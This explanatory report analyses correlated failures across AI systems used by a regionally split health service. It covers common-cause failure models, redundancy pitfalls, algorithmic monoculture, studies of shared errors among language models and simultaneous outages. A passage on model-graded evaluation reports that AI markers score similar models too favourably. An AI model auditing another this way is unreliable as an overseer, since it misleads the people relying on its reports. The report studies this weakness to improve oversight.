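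Jones also reports that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures, so 0.1 is a sensible starting value. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, the checklist in the safety standard IEC 61508 gives values between 0.5 and 10 per cent, depending on the type of equipment, and an older checklist by Humphreys gives up to 30 per cent for systems with the worst score on every count. With values of 0.5 and 30 per cent, the chance of total failure in the health service would be 0.01 and 0.6 per cent respectively. Rausand and Lundteigen also report criticism that the scores in the IEC checklist look arbitrary and that even designers find many of its questions hard to answer.

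These values describe physical equipment, where even identical parts wear out at different times. Copies of a model do not vary in this way, so for a flaw in the weights, β is close to 1 and the formula gives 2 per cent however many regions there are. For separately built models, β depends on how often they make the same mistakes, which researchers have started to measure.

The beta-factor model counts every common-cause event as a failure of all five regions, although a common cause might reach only the two whose developers bought the same training data. The model therefore overstates the chance of total failure and understates the chance that two or three regions fail together.

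The timing of failures matters too. If each failure lasts a week, two regions that fail for unrelated reasons in the same year have only about a 4 per cent chance of being down at the same time, so independent failures are even less of a threat than the table suggests. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish common causes that hit every unit at once, as a shock, from those that gradually increase the stress on them. A wrong entry in a shared drug database would be a shock, while a gradual change in how patients describe their symptoms would be a stress, and the other four regions would have time to stop their systems after the first ran into trouble.

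### How harm grows with the number of failures

A country that splits its system accepts a small failure every ten years or so in exchange for avoiding a national one every fifty. Whether this is a good bargain depends on how harm grows as more regions fail. If h(k) is the harm when k regions fail, then

expected harm = sum over k of P(k regions fail) × h(k)

The table applies this to three kinds of harm, in millions of euros a year.

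| How harm grows | One system | Five independent | Five with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for each region that fails | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 for each region, but 1,000 if all fail | 20 | 1 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 as soon as any region fails | 20 | 96 | 89 |

The first row applies to a fault that makes patients with minor complaints wait too long. Delays in one region do not worsen those in another, so the expected total is the same however the service arranges its systems. The value of β makes no difference either, because each region's overall chance of failure stays at 2 per cent. Splitting may still appeal to a finance ministry that prefers small, regular losses to a rare large one.

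Splitting reduces risk most when only a joint failure is catastrophic. If the system in one region fails, neighbouring regions can send nurses and ambulances, but after a national failure no region can spare them. Even with a realistic amount of common-cause failure, expected harm falls from 20 million to 2.9 million. Two million of that comes from the 0.2 per cent chance that all five systems fail together, so further effort should go into reducing β.

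The last row describes a leak of patient records when each of five regional suppliers holds a copy of the whole national register. A break-in at any one of them exposes everyone's records, so five suppliers are nearly five times as likely as one to have a leak in a given year. Common-cause failure lowers this risk slightly, because leaks that happen together affect fewer years than leaks that happen separately. To match the risk of a single national system, each independent supplier would have to cut its yearly chance of a leak from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to the unilateralist's curse, in which any one of several well-meaning actors can take a harmful step on behalf of all.

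The service can partly choose which row it is in. If each supplier held only its own region's records, a leak would expose a fifth of the population, and the harm would add up across leaks. Choosing to use five models therefore also requires deciding what each model can access. One deployment can also fall under several rows at once, because the same split can reduce the risk of a national breakdown in sorting while increasing the risk from theft.

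### Extra systems that bring new dangers

In the beta-factor model, the chance of a common-cause failure stays at βp however many systems there are. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argues that adding units can raise that chance. He was writing about the rush to put more guards around American nuclear facilities after the September 11, 2001 attacks, and warned that the extra guards could increase the risks they were meant to reduce.

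The argument starts with aircraft engines. Another engine can keep a plane flying if the others stop, but it can also explode or catch fire and bring the plane down. In a passage that Farnam Street reproduces, Sagan assumes that 40 per cent of engine failures destroy all the other engines. If c is the fraction of failures that spread in this way, then for small probabilities

P(all fail) ≈ ncp + ((1 − c)p)^n

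The first term now grows with n. With Sagan's c of 40 per cent and the health service's p of 2 per cent, the chance of total failure is 2 per cent with one system, 1.6 per cent with two, 2.4 per cent with three and 3.9 per cent with five. Total failure is least likely with two systems, and almost twice as likely with five as with one. According to Sagan, Boeing made this kind of calculation when it chose two engines for the 777 rather than three or more.

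The first term equals p when c is 1/n, so n systems do worse than one once c exceeds roughly 1/n. Five regional systems therefore increase the risk of a national failure if more than about one regional failure in five brings down the rest. This could happen if the regions automatically send patients to one another and none has spare capacity.

Equipment that connects the parts can itself be dangerous. Farnam Street mentions the near-meltdown at the Fermi reactor, where an emergency safety device broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. Suppose the health service adds a switching program that sends each patient to whichever regional model is working. If that program has its own 2 per cent chance of failing each year and no patient can reach a model without it, the chance of a national failure rises back to about 2.2 per cent, slightly higher than before the split.

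Sagan's second concern is shirking. People may be less careful when they know others are also keeping watch, a problem that spare pumps don't have. Norman's example is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews, and Norman suspects that their number was part of the reason they missed the error. Five regional safety teams would run the same risk if each assumed that another had already tested the component they all use.

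Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply published with Sagan's article, shows how much this argument depends on its numbers. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, two guards succeed 84 per cent of the time, four succeed 76 per cent of the time, and six always fail. Bunn instead assumes that each additional guard reduces every guard's effectiveness to 85 per cent of its previous level. Five guards then succeed about 92 per cent of the time. If the multiplier is 95 per cent, success quickly becomes nearly certain and stays so for any force of realistic size.

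Bunn found the multiplication more plausible, because many facilities around the world employ large guard forces and their managers evidently do not think that a sixth guard makes the rest worthless. But nobody had public data on the strength of these effects, and Bunn concluded that reasoning from first principles could not settle the question. Bunn proposed collecting results from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already had to stage. A health service could similarly plant known errors in each region's model, then count how many the regional team catches alone and how many it catches when it knows that others are checking too.

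The third problem is overcompensation, meaning that people take more risks because they feel protected. Sagan's main case is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after two rubber seals in a booster joint failed in unusually cold weather. The second seal was a backup for the first. On the night before the launch, four senior managers at the company that made the booster dropped their support for a postponement after a NASA official reminded them of the backup. But the cold stiffened both seals. The case shows people treating two parts with a common weakness as independent. It does not prove Sagan's account, because others have blamed pressure to launch on time or a culture that had come to accept deviations as normal.

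The beta-factor formula can give a rough estimate of the effect of overcompensation. If the health service felt safe with five systems and stopped having nurses check their decisions, p might rise from 2 to 5 per cent. With β at 0.1, the chance of a national failure would be 0.5 per cent, still well below the 2 per cent for a single system with the checks in place. However, the expected share of patients affected, which splitting alone would leave unchanged, would rise from 2 to 5 per cent.

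Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation of a security force that keeps hiring until the public feels safe. Common-mode error, here infiltrators among the guards, was enough to make the policy backfire. Shirking wasted resources and made the infiltration problem worse. Overcompensation alone did not make the policy backfire, but it left the system more exposed to infiltrators. Security declined partly because Ghaffarzadegan held the capacity to supervise guards constant while their number grew. The simulation can show that Sagan's reasoning is coherent, but the size of the effects comes from assumptions. Ghaffarzadegan also cites a critic, Yellman, who thinks Sagan exaggerated the pitfalls of redundancy.

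Some evidence suggests that guards can themselves be a threat. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. The comparable worry for the health service is that a regulator able to inspect one AI supplier thoroughly might have to oversee five with the same staff.

### What happens to each system's own failure rate

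The calculations so far mostly use the same 2 per cent chance of failure for small and large systems, but splitting a system is likely to change that figure. The service may have to divide one testing budget among five models, and a regional operator may be unable to hire specialists that a national one could employ full time.

Bunn describes a similar decline in quality when security forces expand quickly. Existing guards work longer hours, employers shorten training and background checks to fill posts, and facilities hold down pay to limit the cost. Interviews with guards suggested that all of this was happening at some American nuclear plants after regulators ordered more security. Bunn also says quality might improve with numbers, because a larger force can require two people to be present for any critical task, and guards who expect to win are more likely to stand and fight. For AI,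 adding a second supplier might improve the first one's work because the service could now leave the first supplier.

How much less reliable the health service can let each regional system be depends on the kind of harm it is trying to avoid. This table gives the highest yearly chance of failure each regional system can have if five of them are to do at least as well as one national system with a 2 per cent yearly chance of failure.

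| The harm to avoid | Five independent | Five with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of all regions together | 46% | 20% |
| Harm that adds up across regions | 2% | 2% |
| Failure of any region | 0.4% | 0.44% |

If the only concern is a national breakdown, regional systems could be almost ten times worse than the national one and still be the better choice. If the concern is total harm, any loss of quality counts against splitting. So people who disagree about splitting may agree about how good small operators are and differ only about which harm matters most.

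Heavy use also exposes flaws sooner. A national model makes a one-in-10,000 error about once a day, while a regional one makes it only every five days. If staff recognise the pattern after ten cases, the flaw harms ten patients either way. But if five different regional models each have a different flaw, it takes fifty cases to find them all. Regions can avoid some of this harm by publishing their errors, so that the other four can check their own models for the same fault.

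Splitting a system can make it less attractive to attackers, but it can also give them more targets. Suppose five regions each hold records worth 1 million euros to criminals, and breaking into a system costs 3 million. A national system holding all the records is worth attacking, but five separate regional systems are not. If the cost of a break-in falls to half a million, all five are worth attacking, and their defences may be weaker than those a national operator could afford. If the systems share a weakness, criminals who find it once may be able to use it against all of them.

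The formulas work less well for attacks than for accidents. Bunn points out that security systems have to withstand intelligent people who may think of something the designers did not. Someone who wants to cause a national failure can gain access to one region after another and then strike them all on the same day. Multiplying five small probabilities is a poor way to estimate that risk, because the attacker would plan for the regions to fail together.

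### Individually safe choices that make collapse likelier

A region can also make the whole country less safe by making itself safer. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) study this problem in banking in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. In their model, each bank spreads its money over several assets and fails if its losses are too large. Diversifying makes each bank less likely to fail. But if all the banks diversify in the same way, their holdings become similar, and many of them can fail in the same bad year. Because the economic damage grows faster than the number of failed banks, a regulator may want banks to accept a little more individual risk so that they differ from one another.

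For example, suppose there are two banks and two assets. Each year, each asset has a 10 per cent chance of losing 30 per cent of its value and a 1 per cent chance of losing 80 per cent, independently of the other. A bank fails if it loses more than 20 per cent of its money. If each bank holds a different asset, each fails with probability 11 per cent and both fail with probability 1.2 per cent. If each bank instead puts half its money in each asset, it survives a 30 per cent fall in one of them. It fails only if both assets fall or either loses 80 per cent, which has a probability of about 3 per cent, but the two banks always fail together because they hold the same assets.

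Diversifying has cut each bank's risk of failure by almost three quarters but made joint collapse two and a half times as likely. It is still the better arrangement unless a joint collapse costs more than about eleven times as much as a single failure. With four such assets, the banks could avoid this trade-off. One could hold two and the other could hold the remaining two, so each would fail 3 per cent of the time and both would fail together less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Beale and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators encourage banks to diversify in different ways.

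Suppose one model on the market is clearly the best and would cut a region's yearly chance of failure from 2 to 1 per cent. Each of the five regions has good reason to buy it. Once all five have done so, most of their remaining failures would have a common cause, so β might rise from 0.1 to 0.8. The chance of a national failure would then rise from 0.2 to 0.8 per cent, even though each region's own chance of failure had halved.

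If a regional failure costs 10 million and a national one costs 1,000 million, the expected yearly harm is 2.9 million when the regions use different models and 8.1 million when they all use the best one. The common model is the better choice if a national failure costs less than about 130 million. A regional manager comparing test scores would not see these figures, and the manager's budget would cover only part of the cost of a national failure. The national service would have to require some regions to use a different model, or pay them to do so, and explain to their patients why they were getting the second-best one.

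## Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

Buying from five developers protects a health service against a national failure only to the extent that the five models go wrong in different cases. N-version programming, an idea from 1978, relies on a similar condition in ordinary software. Several teams write the same program separately, and a voting program takes the majority answer. If each of three versions fails once in 1,000 runs, and the failures are independent, at least two fail together only about three times in a million runs.

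### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

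Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255, and on two tests eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson therefore rejected the assumption of independence.

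Some pairs of programs failed on the same tests far more often than others. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one of the California programs failed on every one of those tests, though less than one shared failure would be expected by chance. Another Virginia program failed 53 times and shared only two of those failures with any of the 18 California programs.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Others remembered that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero but forgot that the same is true at 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody, and that testing removes occasional slips but leaves the misconceptions that many people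 share. If so, better testing would make each program more reliable but the remaining failures more alike.

The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted. Some of the method's supporters attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people are now trying the method again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce. But if the same language model writes every version, the versions are likely to have even more in common than those the 27 students wrote.

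### A better algorithm that leads to worse decisions

Shared errors can do damage even when no system breaks down. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's own judgement. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and the second takes the highest remaining candidate on its list.

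Suppose two candidates are equally strong and a third is weak. A firm's own ranking puts the weak candidate first 10 per cent of the time, second 40 per cent and last 50 per cent. The algorithm never ranks the weak candidate first, and ranks them second 39 per cent of the time and last 61 per cent. The table shows the chance that a firm ends up with the weak candidate, averaged over hiring first and hiring second.

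| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own ranking | 18.5% | 20% |
| The algorithm | 8.8% | 19.5% |

If both firms use the algorithm, the first to hire always gets a strong candidate. The second has to take the algorithm's second choice, who is weak 39 per cent of the time, so the average rate of weak hires across the two firms is 19.5 per cent.

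If both firms use their own rankings, the first to hire picks the weak candidate 10 per cent of the time. In the other 90 per cent of cases, the second firm chooses between the weak candidate and one strong one. It picks the weak candidate in 30 per cent of those cases. That figure is the 10 per cent chance that it ranked the weak candidate first, plus half of the 40 per cent chance that it ranked them second, because half the time its first choice has already been hired. The second firm therefore picks the weak candidate 27 per cent of the time overall, and the average for the two firms is 18.5 per cent.

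Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. But one of them then hires the weak candidate 39 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent if both had relied on their own judgement. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow every driver. The best arrangement in this example is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other its own ranking. That lowers the figure to about 29 per cent, but the firm without the algorithm would have no reason to agree to it.

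Kleinberg and Raghavan prove the general result under two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when the firm that hires first is less accurate. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though doing so leaves them jointly worse off.

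The result depends on competition for the same people, so it could apply to five regions that use one model to recruit doctors, but not to five regions that each sort their own patients. For sorting, the concern is that if one model misjudges a patient, any of the others would have misjudged that patient too.

### People whom every system gets wrong

In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which is that models that share components, such as training data or a base model, are more likely to produce the same outcomes for the same people. If it is right, a job applicant who tries several employers, or a patient who asks for a second opinion, may get much the same answer each time.

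In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups and Bommasani (2023) examined eleven datasets of text, images and speech and consistently found people whom every available model misclassified. Improvements to individual models rarely reduced the number of such people. The models' combined results also showed racial disparities that did not appear in human predictions.

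A model can improve without helping the people whom both models miss. Suppose one model misses patients 1 to 10 on a list of emergencies and another misses patients 6 to 15. An update that lets the first model recognise patients 1 to 5 halves its errors, but both models still miss patients 6 to 10. A buyer who looks only at each model's accuracy would not notice that the shared errors remain.

### How alike language models are

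In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard at Stanford. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

If two models both get a HELM question wrong, they would pick the same one of its three wrong options a third of the time by chance. The average pair did so 60 per cent of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

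Models agreed more often if they had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these factors. On HELM, sharing a developer added about 2 percentage points to the rate of agreement, while having two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 13.5 points. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added only 5 points, slightly less than sharing a developer or an architecture did.

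Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms shared one model, 75 per cent of applicants would get no interview, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms used 20 independent rankings. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20 per cent got no interview. Some firms would have picked the same model, but 20 random picks from 20 models give about 13 different ones, and 13 independent rankings would leave only 2 per cent without an interview. Using a mixture of models therefore excluded far fewer people than a single model would, but still far more than independent models would.

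Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a different way. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so they compared the agreement between two models with what they would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

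Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would agree on about 65 per cent of the questions, nearly always because both were right. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, κ is about 0.42, where 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. Goel and colleagues used the probability each model assigned to every option, so the measure also reflects how confident the models were.

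Researchers divided 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. It was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and using a different architecture, Mamba, did not seem enough to avoid it.

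In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from each forecast and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. Spiro concluded that the three models were in effect a single forecaster with some noise.

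This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both models' errors are measured against the same outcome. If half the events happen, two forecasters who choose random numbers between 0 and 1 will have errors with a correlation of 0.75. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, which is a clearer sign of a shared fault.

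Spiro also looked for signs that people had adopted the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but mostly because both were closer to what eventually happened. Spiro found no significant further effect, though the test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size. The human forecasters were also more accurate than any of the models, so they had little reason to copy the models. Before ChatGPT, human errors already varied by topic in much the same way as the models' errors. This may mean that models learned human biases from their training data, but the comparison covered only five topics.

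| Study | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 349 on Hugging Face, 71 on HELM, 20 on résumés | Same wrong answer in 42% and 60% of shared errors on the two leaderboards |
| Goel and colleagues | 130 on Hugging Face | Mistakes more similar among more accurate models |
| Spiro | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Error correlation of 0.77, but random forecasts can give 0.75 |

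Two of the three studies found that similarity rises with capability, but they partly used the same leaderboard, so they are not fully independent. Errors in the answer key could also produce some of the trend. When the key is wrong, good models will tend to give the same correct answer and be marked wrong together. If the key is wrong on 2 per cent of questions, those questions would make up about 5 per cent of the errors of a model that fails 40 per cent of the test, and about 20 per cent of the errors of one that fails 10 per cent. None of the studies covers models as capable as those on sale in late 2026, so applying the trend to current models is an extrapolation.

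Better models can be safer together even as their errors become more correlated, because they can make fewer joint errors. Two models that each misjudge 20 per cent of patients and share 40 per cent of their errors are both wrong about 8 per cent of patients. If their successors each misjudge 5 per cent and share 80 per cent of their errors, they are both wrong about only 4 per cent. Toups and Bommasani's finding is a reason not to assume that joint errors will fall in this way.

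Similarity also makes it harder for one model to check another. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' answers without an answer key. The markers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, by 51 per cent to 41. If a health service uses one supplier's model to audit another's, the report will probably be too favourable.

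### The case for a single algorithm

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics believe. Raghavan had helped to start the debate by working with Kleinberg on the hiring paradox described above.

The most common objection to firms sharing an algorithm is that the people it rejects will have nowhere else to go. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one however many algorithms the firms use. Once the top candidate has been hired, the first firm's second choice becomes the next firm's first choice. They argue that the simulation by Kim and colleagues shows who gets interviews, which matters much less than who gets jobs, though they accept that an interview can have some value in itself, for example as practice.

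Critics also fear that one biased algorithm could shut out a whole social group, whereas 90 algorithms are unlikely to share the same bias. Hedden and Raghavan point out that people can be left without a job even if no algorithm ranks them last. Someone every algorithm ranks second may get nothing if each algorithm ranks a different person first. Using a single algorithm is riskier for groups that many of the available algorithms are extremely biased against, but if no algorithm has such a bias, only a mixture could leave a whole group without jobs. A single algorithm is also easier to inspect for discrimination.

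They think people's ability to improve their own prospects is a consideration both for and against using a single algorithm. A single algorithm gives applicants one target to game, but with many algorithms, people gain by sending more applications, which favours those with more time and money.

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Firms that judge candidates independently together know more than firms that share one estimate. But the measurements on language models confirm that real algorithms are not independent, so a mixture gains less than the theory suggests. Firms can also look for new information when it would give them an advantage. Hedden and Raghavan cite a result that the best achievable total quality is at most twice what firms reach when they choose for themselves.

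Their main answer is the ensemble, a single algorithm that combines the estimates of several. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared an ensemble made the best hires. Firms with separate algorithms did almost as well, and firms that shared one ordinary algorithm did worse.

Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about exploration the most compelling. If a shared algorithm underrates someone after a few bad results, nobody may give that person another chance. They prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely to identify the better of two options than one group that shares all its information. They add that online platforms deliberately try out uncertain options and that differences in taste produce some exploration anyway. In their hiring simulations, separate algorithms still beat an ordinary shared one, but an ensemble made better hiring decisions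 than either and learned about as much as the separate algorithms.

The argument about exclusion works best where the number of places is fixed. It would apply to a clinic allocating 100 appointments a week, but not to a health service recognising heart attacks. If every model wrongly classifies a patient as safe to stay at home, the patient suffers a harm that a different model might have prevented, and usually nobody else gains. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that film awards, which can all go to the same actor, are different from jobs, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

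Hedden and Raghavan also say little about sudden failure. They mention the comparison with a crop disease that destroys a whole harvest, but the three objections they examine concern exclusion, agency and information. An ensemble may make better decisions in normal operation and still stop everywhere at once after a faulty update. Someone must also keep building and running the separate models, which they admit may be impractical.

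Even so, the ensemble shows a weakness in the five-region plan, which uses only one model per patient. Running several models on every patient and acting on the most cautious answer would miss fewer emergencies but cause more false alarms.

### Several models from the same data

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines whether it is possible to train several models on the same dataset that rarely all fail on the same person. The answer depends on whether the errors come from the data or from chance during training.

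Suppose a heart condition with unusual symptoms affects one patient in 10,000. A set of 10,000 records has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such patient. If it contains none, five models trained on it may all miss the condition, and training a sixth will not help. With 50,000 records, that chance falls to 0.7 per cent. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data needed to reduce the chance of joint failure to γ grows in proportion to log(1/γ). In this example, each tenfold reduction takes about 23,000 more records.

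Giving each of five developers a separate set of 10,000 records also reduces to 0.7 per cent the chance that all of them lack an example, but each developer would still have a 37 per cent chance of lacking one. Giving everyone all 50,000 records is better for gaps of this kind. Dividing the data can help with other errors. Cohen and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, two models trained on separate halves of the data can have a better guarantee against joint error than one model trained on all of it and used twice.

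Chance errors are easier to overcome. Training usually involves random choices, and a different random start may give the right answer from the same data. Let q be the probability that one training run gets a given patient wrong. Let ρ be the probability that two datasets lead to different answers for that patient when the random start is the same. For k runs on one dataset, Cohen and colleagues show that

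P(all k are wrong) ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k

for all but a fraction √ρ of possible datasets, provided q is below one half. With q at 10 per cent, ρ at 1 per cent and five runs, the limit is 0.24 per cent, and it holds for at least 90 per cent of datasets. It may seem odd that consistency across datasets helps to produce variety. The reason is that if the data make little difference to the answer, most of the remaining error comes from the random start, which each new run changes. Training methods with this property can need a great deal of data, however, so Cohen and colleagues consider separate datasets more practical when only a few models are needed.

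Regional systems can still all make the same mistake if they share a base model. Suppose one base model in ten has a flaw that makes any system built on it miss a certain condition 90 per cent of the time, while systems built on the others miss it 1 per cent of the time. Five regional systems built on the same base would all miss the condition about 6 per cent of the time. If they were built on five independent bases, they would all miss it about once in 100,000 times. Each system's own chance of missing it is about 10 per cent in both cases, so testing each region separately would not show the difference.

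### Buying from different developers

The health service can still switch to a second developer if the first raises its prices or releases a faulty update, although both may depend on the same data centres. The measurements suggest that having a second developer gives less protection against errors of judgement.

Suppose two models each sort all 10,000 daily patients into four levels of urgency, each misclassifies about 10 per cent of them, and a nurse decides whenever the models disagree. If the errors are independent, about 33 of the first model's 1,000 daily errors go undetected. If the models share half their errors and choose the same wrong level in 60 per cent of those, as the average pair did on HELM, 300 go undetected. The second model is still useful because it exposes the other 700, but nurses would have to review about 1,200 patients a day, which would take 25 nurses.

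A less accurate second model may be the better choice if its mistakes differ from the first model's. A model that is wrong about 15 per cent of patients, but shares only a fifth of the first model's errors, would let about 120 errors through if the rate of matching answers stayed at 60 per cent. The nurses would then have about 2,200 patients to review. To choose, the service needs to run the candidate models on the same old records and count the errors they share. This overlap can't be worked out from accuracy scores, and it varied widely between the pairs of student programs.

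Such tests can reveal that two models are alike, but they cannot show that rare failures are independent. Butler and Finelli made this point about software that must be extremely reliable in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two models each make a fatal error once in 10,000 patients and the errors are independent, both will fail on the same patient about once in 27 years at 10,000 patients a day. If they share half their errors, this will happen about every two days, and a test would soon reveal it. But if the service tests 100,000 cases and finds no shared error, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, at 95 per cent confidence, which means the models could share almost a third of their fatal errors. The service should plan on that basis unless it has other evidence that the models differ.

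## Outages and shared suppliers

Two models that make different mistakes can still stop working at the same time if they depend on the same equipment. A health service that buys from two developers therefore needs to know who supplies those developers. It also needs to know whether either model could serve all the patients if the other stopped.

### The layers under an AI service

Specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), do the calculations for an AI service. Data centres house the chips and supply power and cooling. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out this computing capacity, along with databases and programs that manage thousands of machines. The network carries each request to a machine that runs the model. Connecting software handles logins and links the model to other systems, such as a hospital's patient records.

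A request fails if any layer fails, and the user usually can't tell which one. Suppose a service has six layers that each work 99.9 per cent of the time and fail independently. The service works 99.4 per cent of the time (0.999^6), so it is down for about 52 hours a year. Two such services with nothing in common would be down together for about 19 minutes a year. If they share one layer, such as a data centre, their joint downtime rises to about nine hours a year, nearly all of it due to the shared layer.

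Even direct competitors share infrastructure. In May 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, leased all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, from SpaceX, whose AI business makes the rival chatbot Grok. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, the site has more than 220,000 GPUs, and Anthropic wanted them because it lacked enough computing power to serve its users. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites Bloomberg for the price of 1.25 billion dollars a month.

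A single change can also take down most of a company's many separate groups of machines. In December 2024, OpenAI installed a new monitoring service on hundreds of such groups around the world. Willison, in *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, quotes the company's explanation that the service made every machine send resource-intensive requests to the software that managed its group. This overwhelmed that software in most of the large groups, and nearly all of OpenAI's products were down for about four hours.

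The best-known outage caused by a shared supplier did not involve AI. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including machines at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, some of them days later.

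### Three services down on one morning

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had problems at the same time. The times in the table are in US Pacific Time and come mainly from the companies' status pages and statements.

| Service | Start | End | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 6:30 | 10:05 | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
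| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 | 8:17, or 9:55 on the status page | A routing error |

Anthropic's first notice concerned three of its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. The company soon said it had found the cause and deployed a fix, but it declined to comment to WIRED. SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that makes Grok and which many reports still call xAI, lost its website, its mobile apps and the service it sells to other companies. It blamed these failures on the outage in Memphis and apologised to "our impacted compute partners" without naming them. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) adds that Elon Musk promised corrective action, but the company did not disclose what had gone wrong at the site.

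OpenAI's spokesperson told WIRED that a routing error had made ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex unavailable to some users for 34 minutes. Pulsetic's copy of the company's status log, *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #6946* (2026), shows an incident lasting almost two hours. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) mentions a further period of errors, which may explain the difference. All three services therefore had problems at the same time for somewhere between half an hour and an hour and a half, though each still worked for some users or with some models.

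Having more than one supplier did not protect everyone. Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several developers, had problems that it blamed on the failures of Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed*. Duke University's IT office told staff and students about problems with both Claude and OpenAI's services in the status notice *AI* (2026).

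### How far the failures were connected

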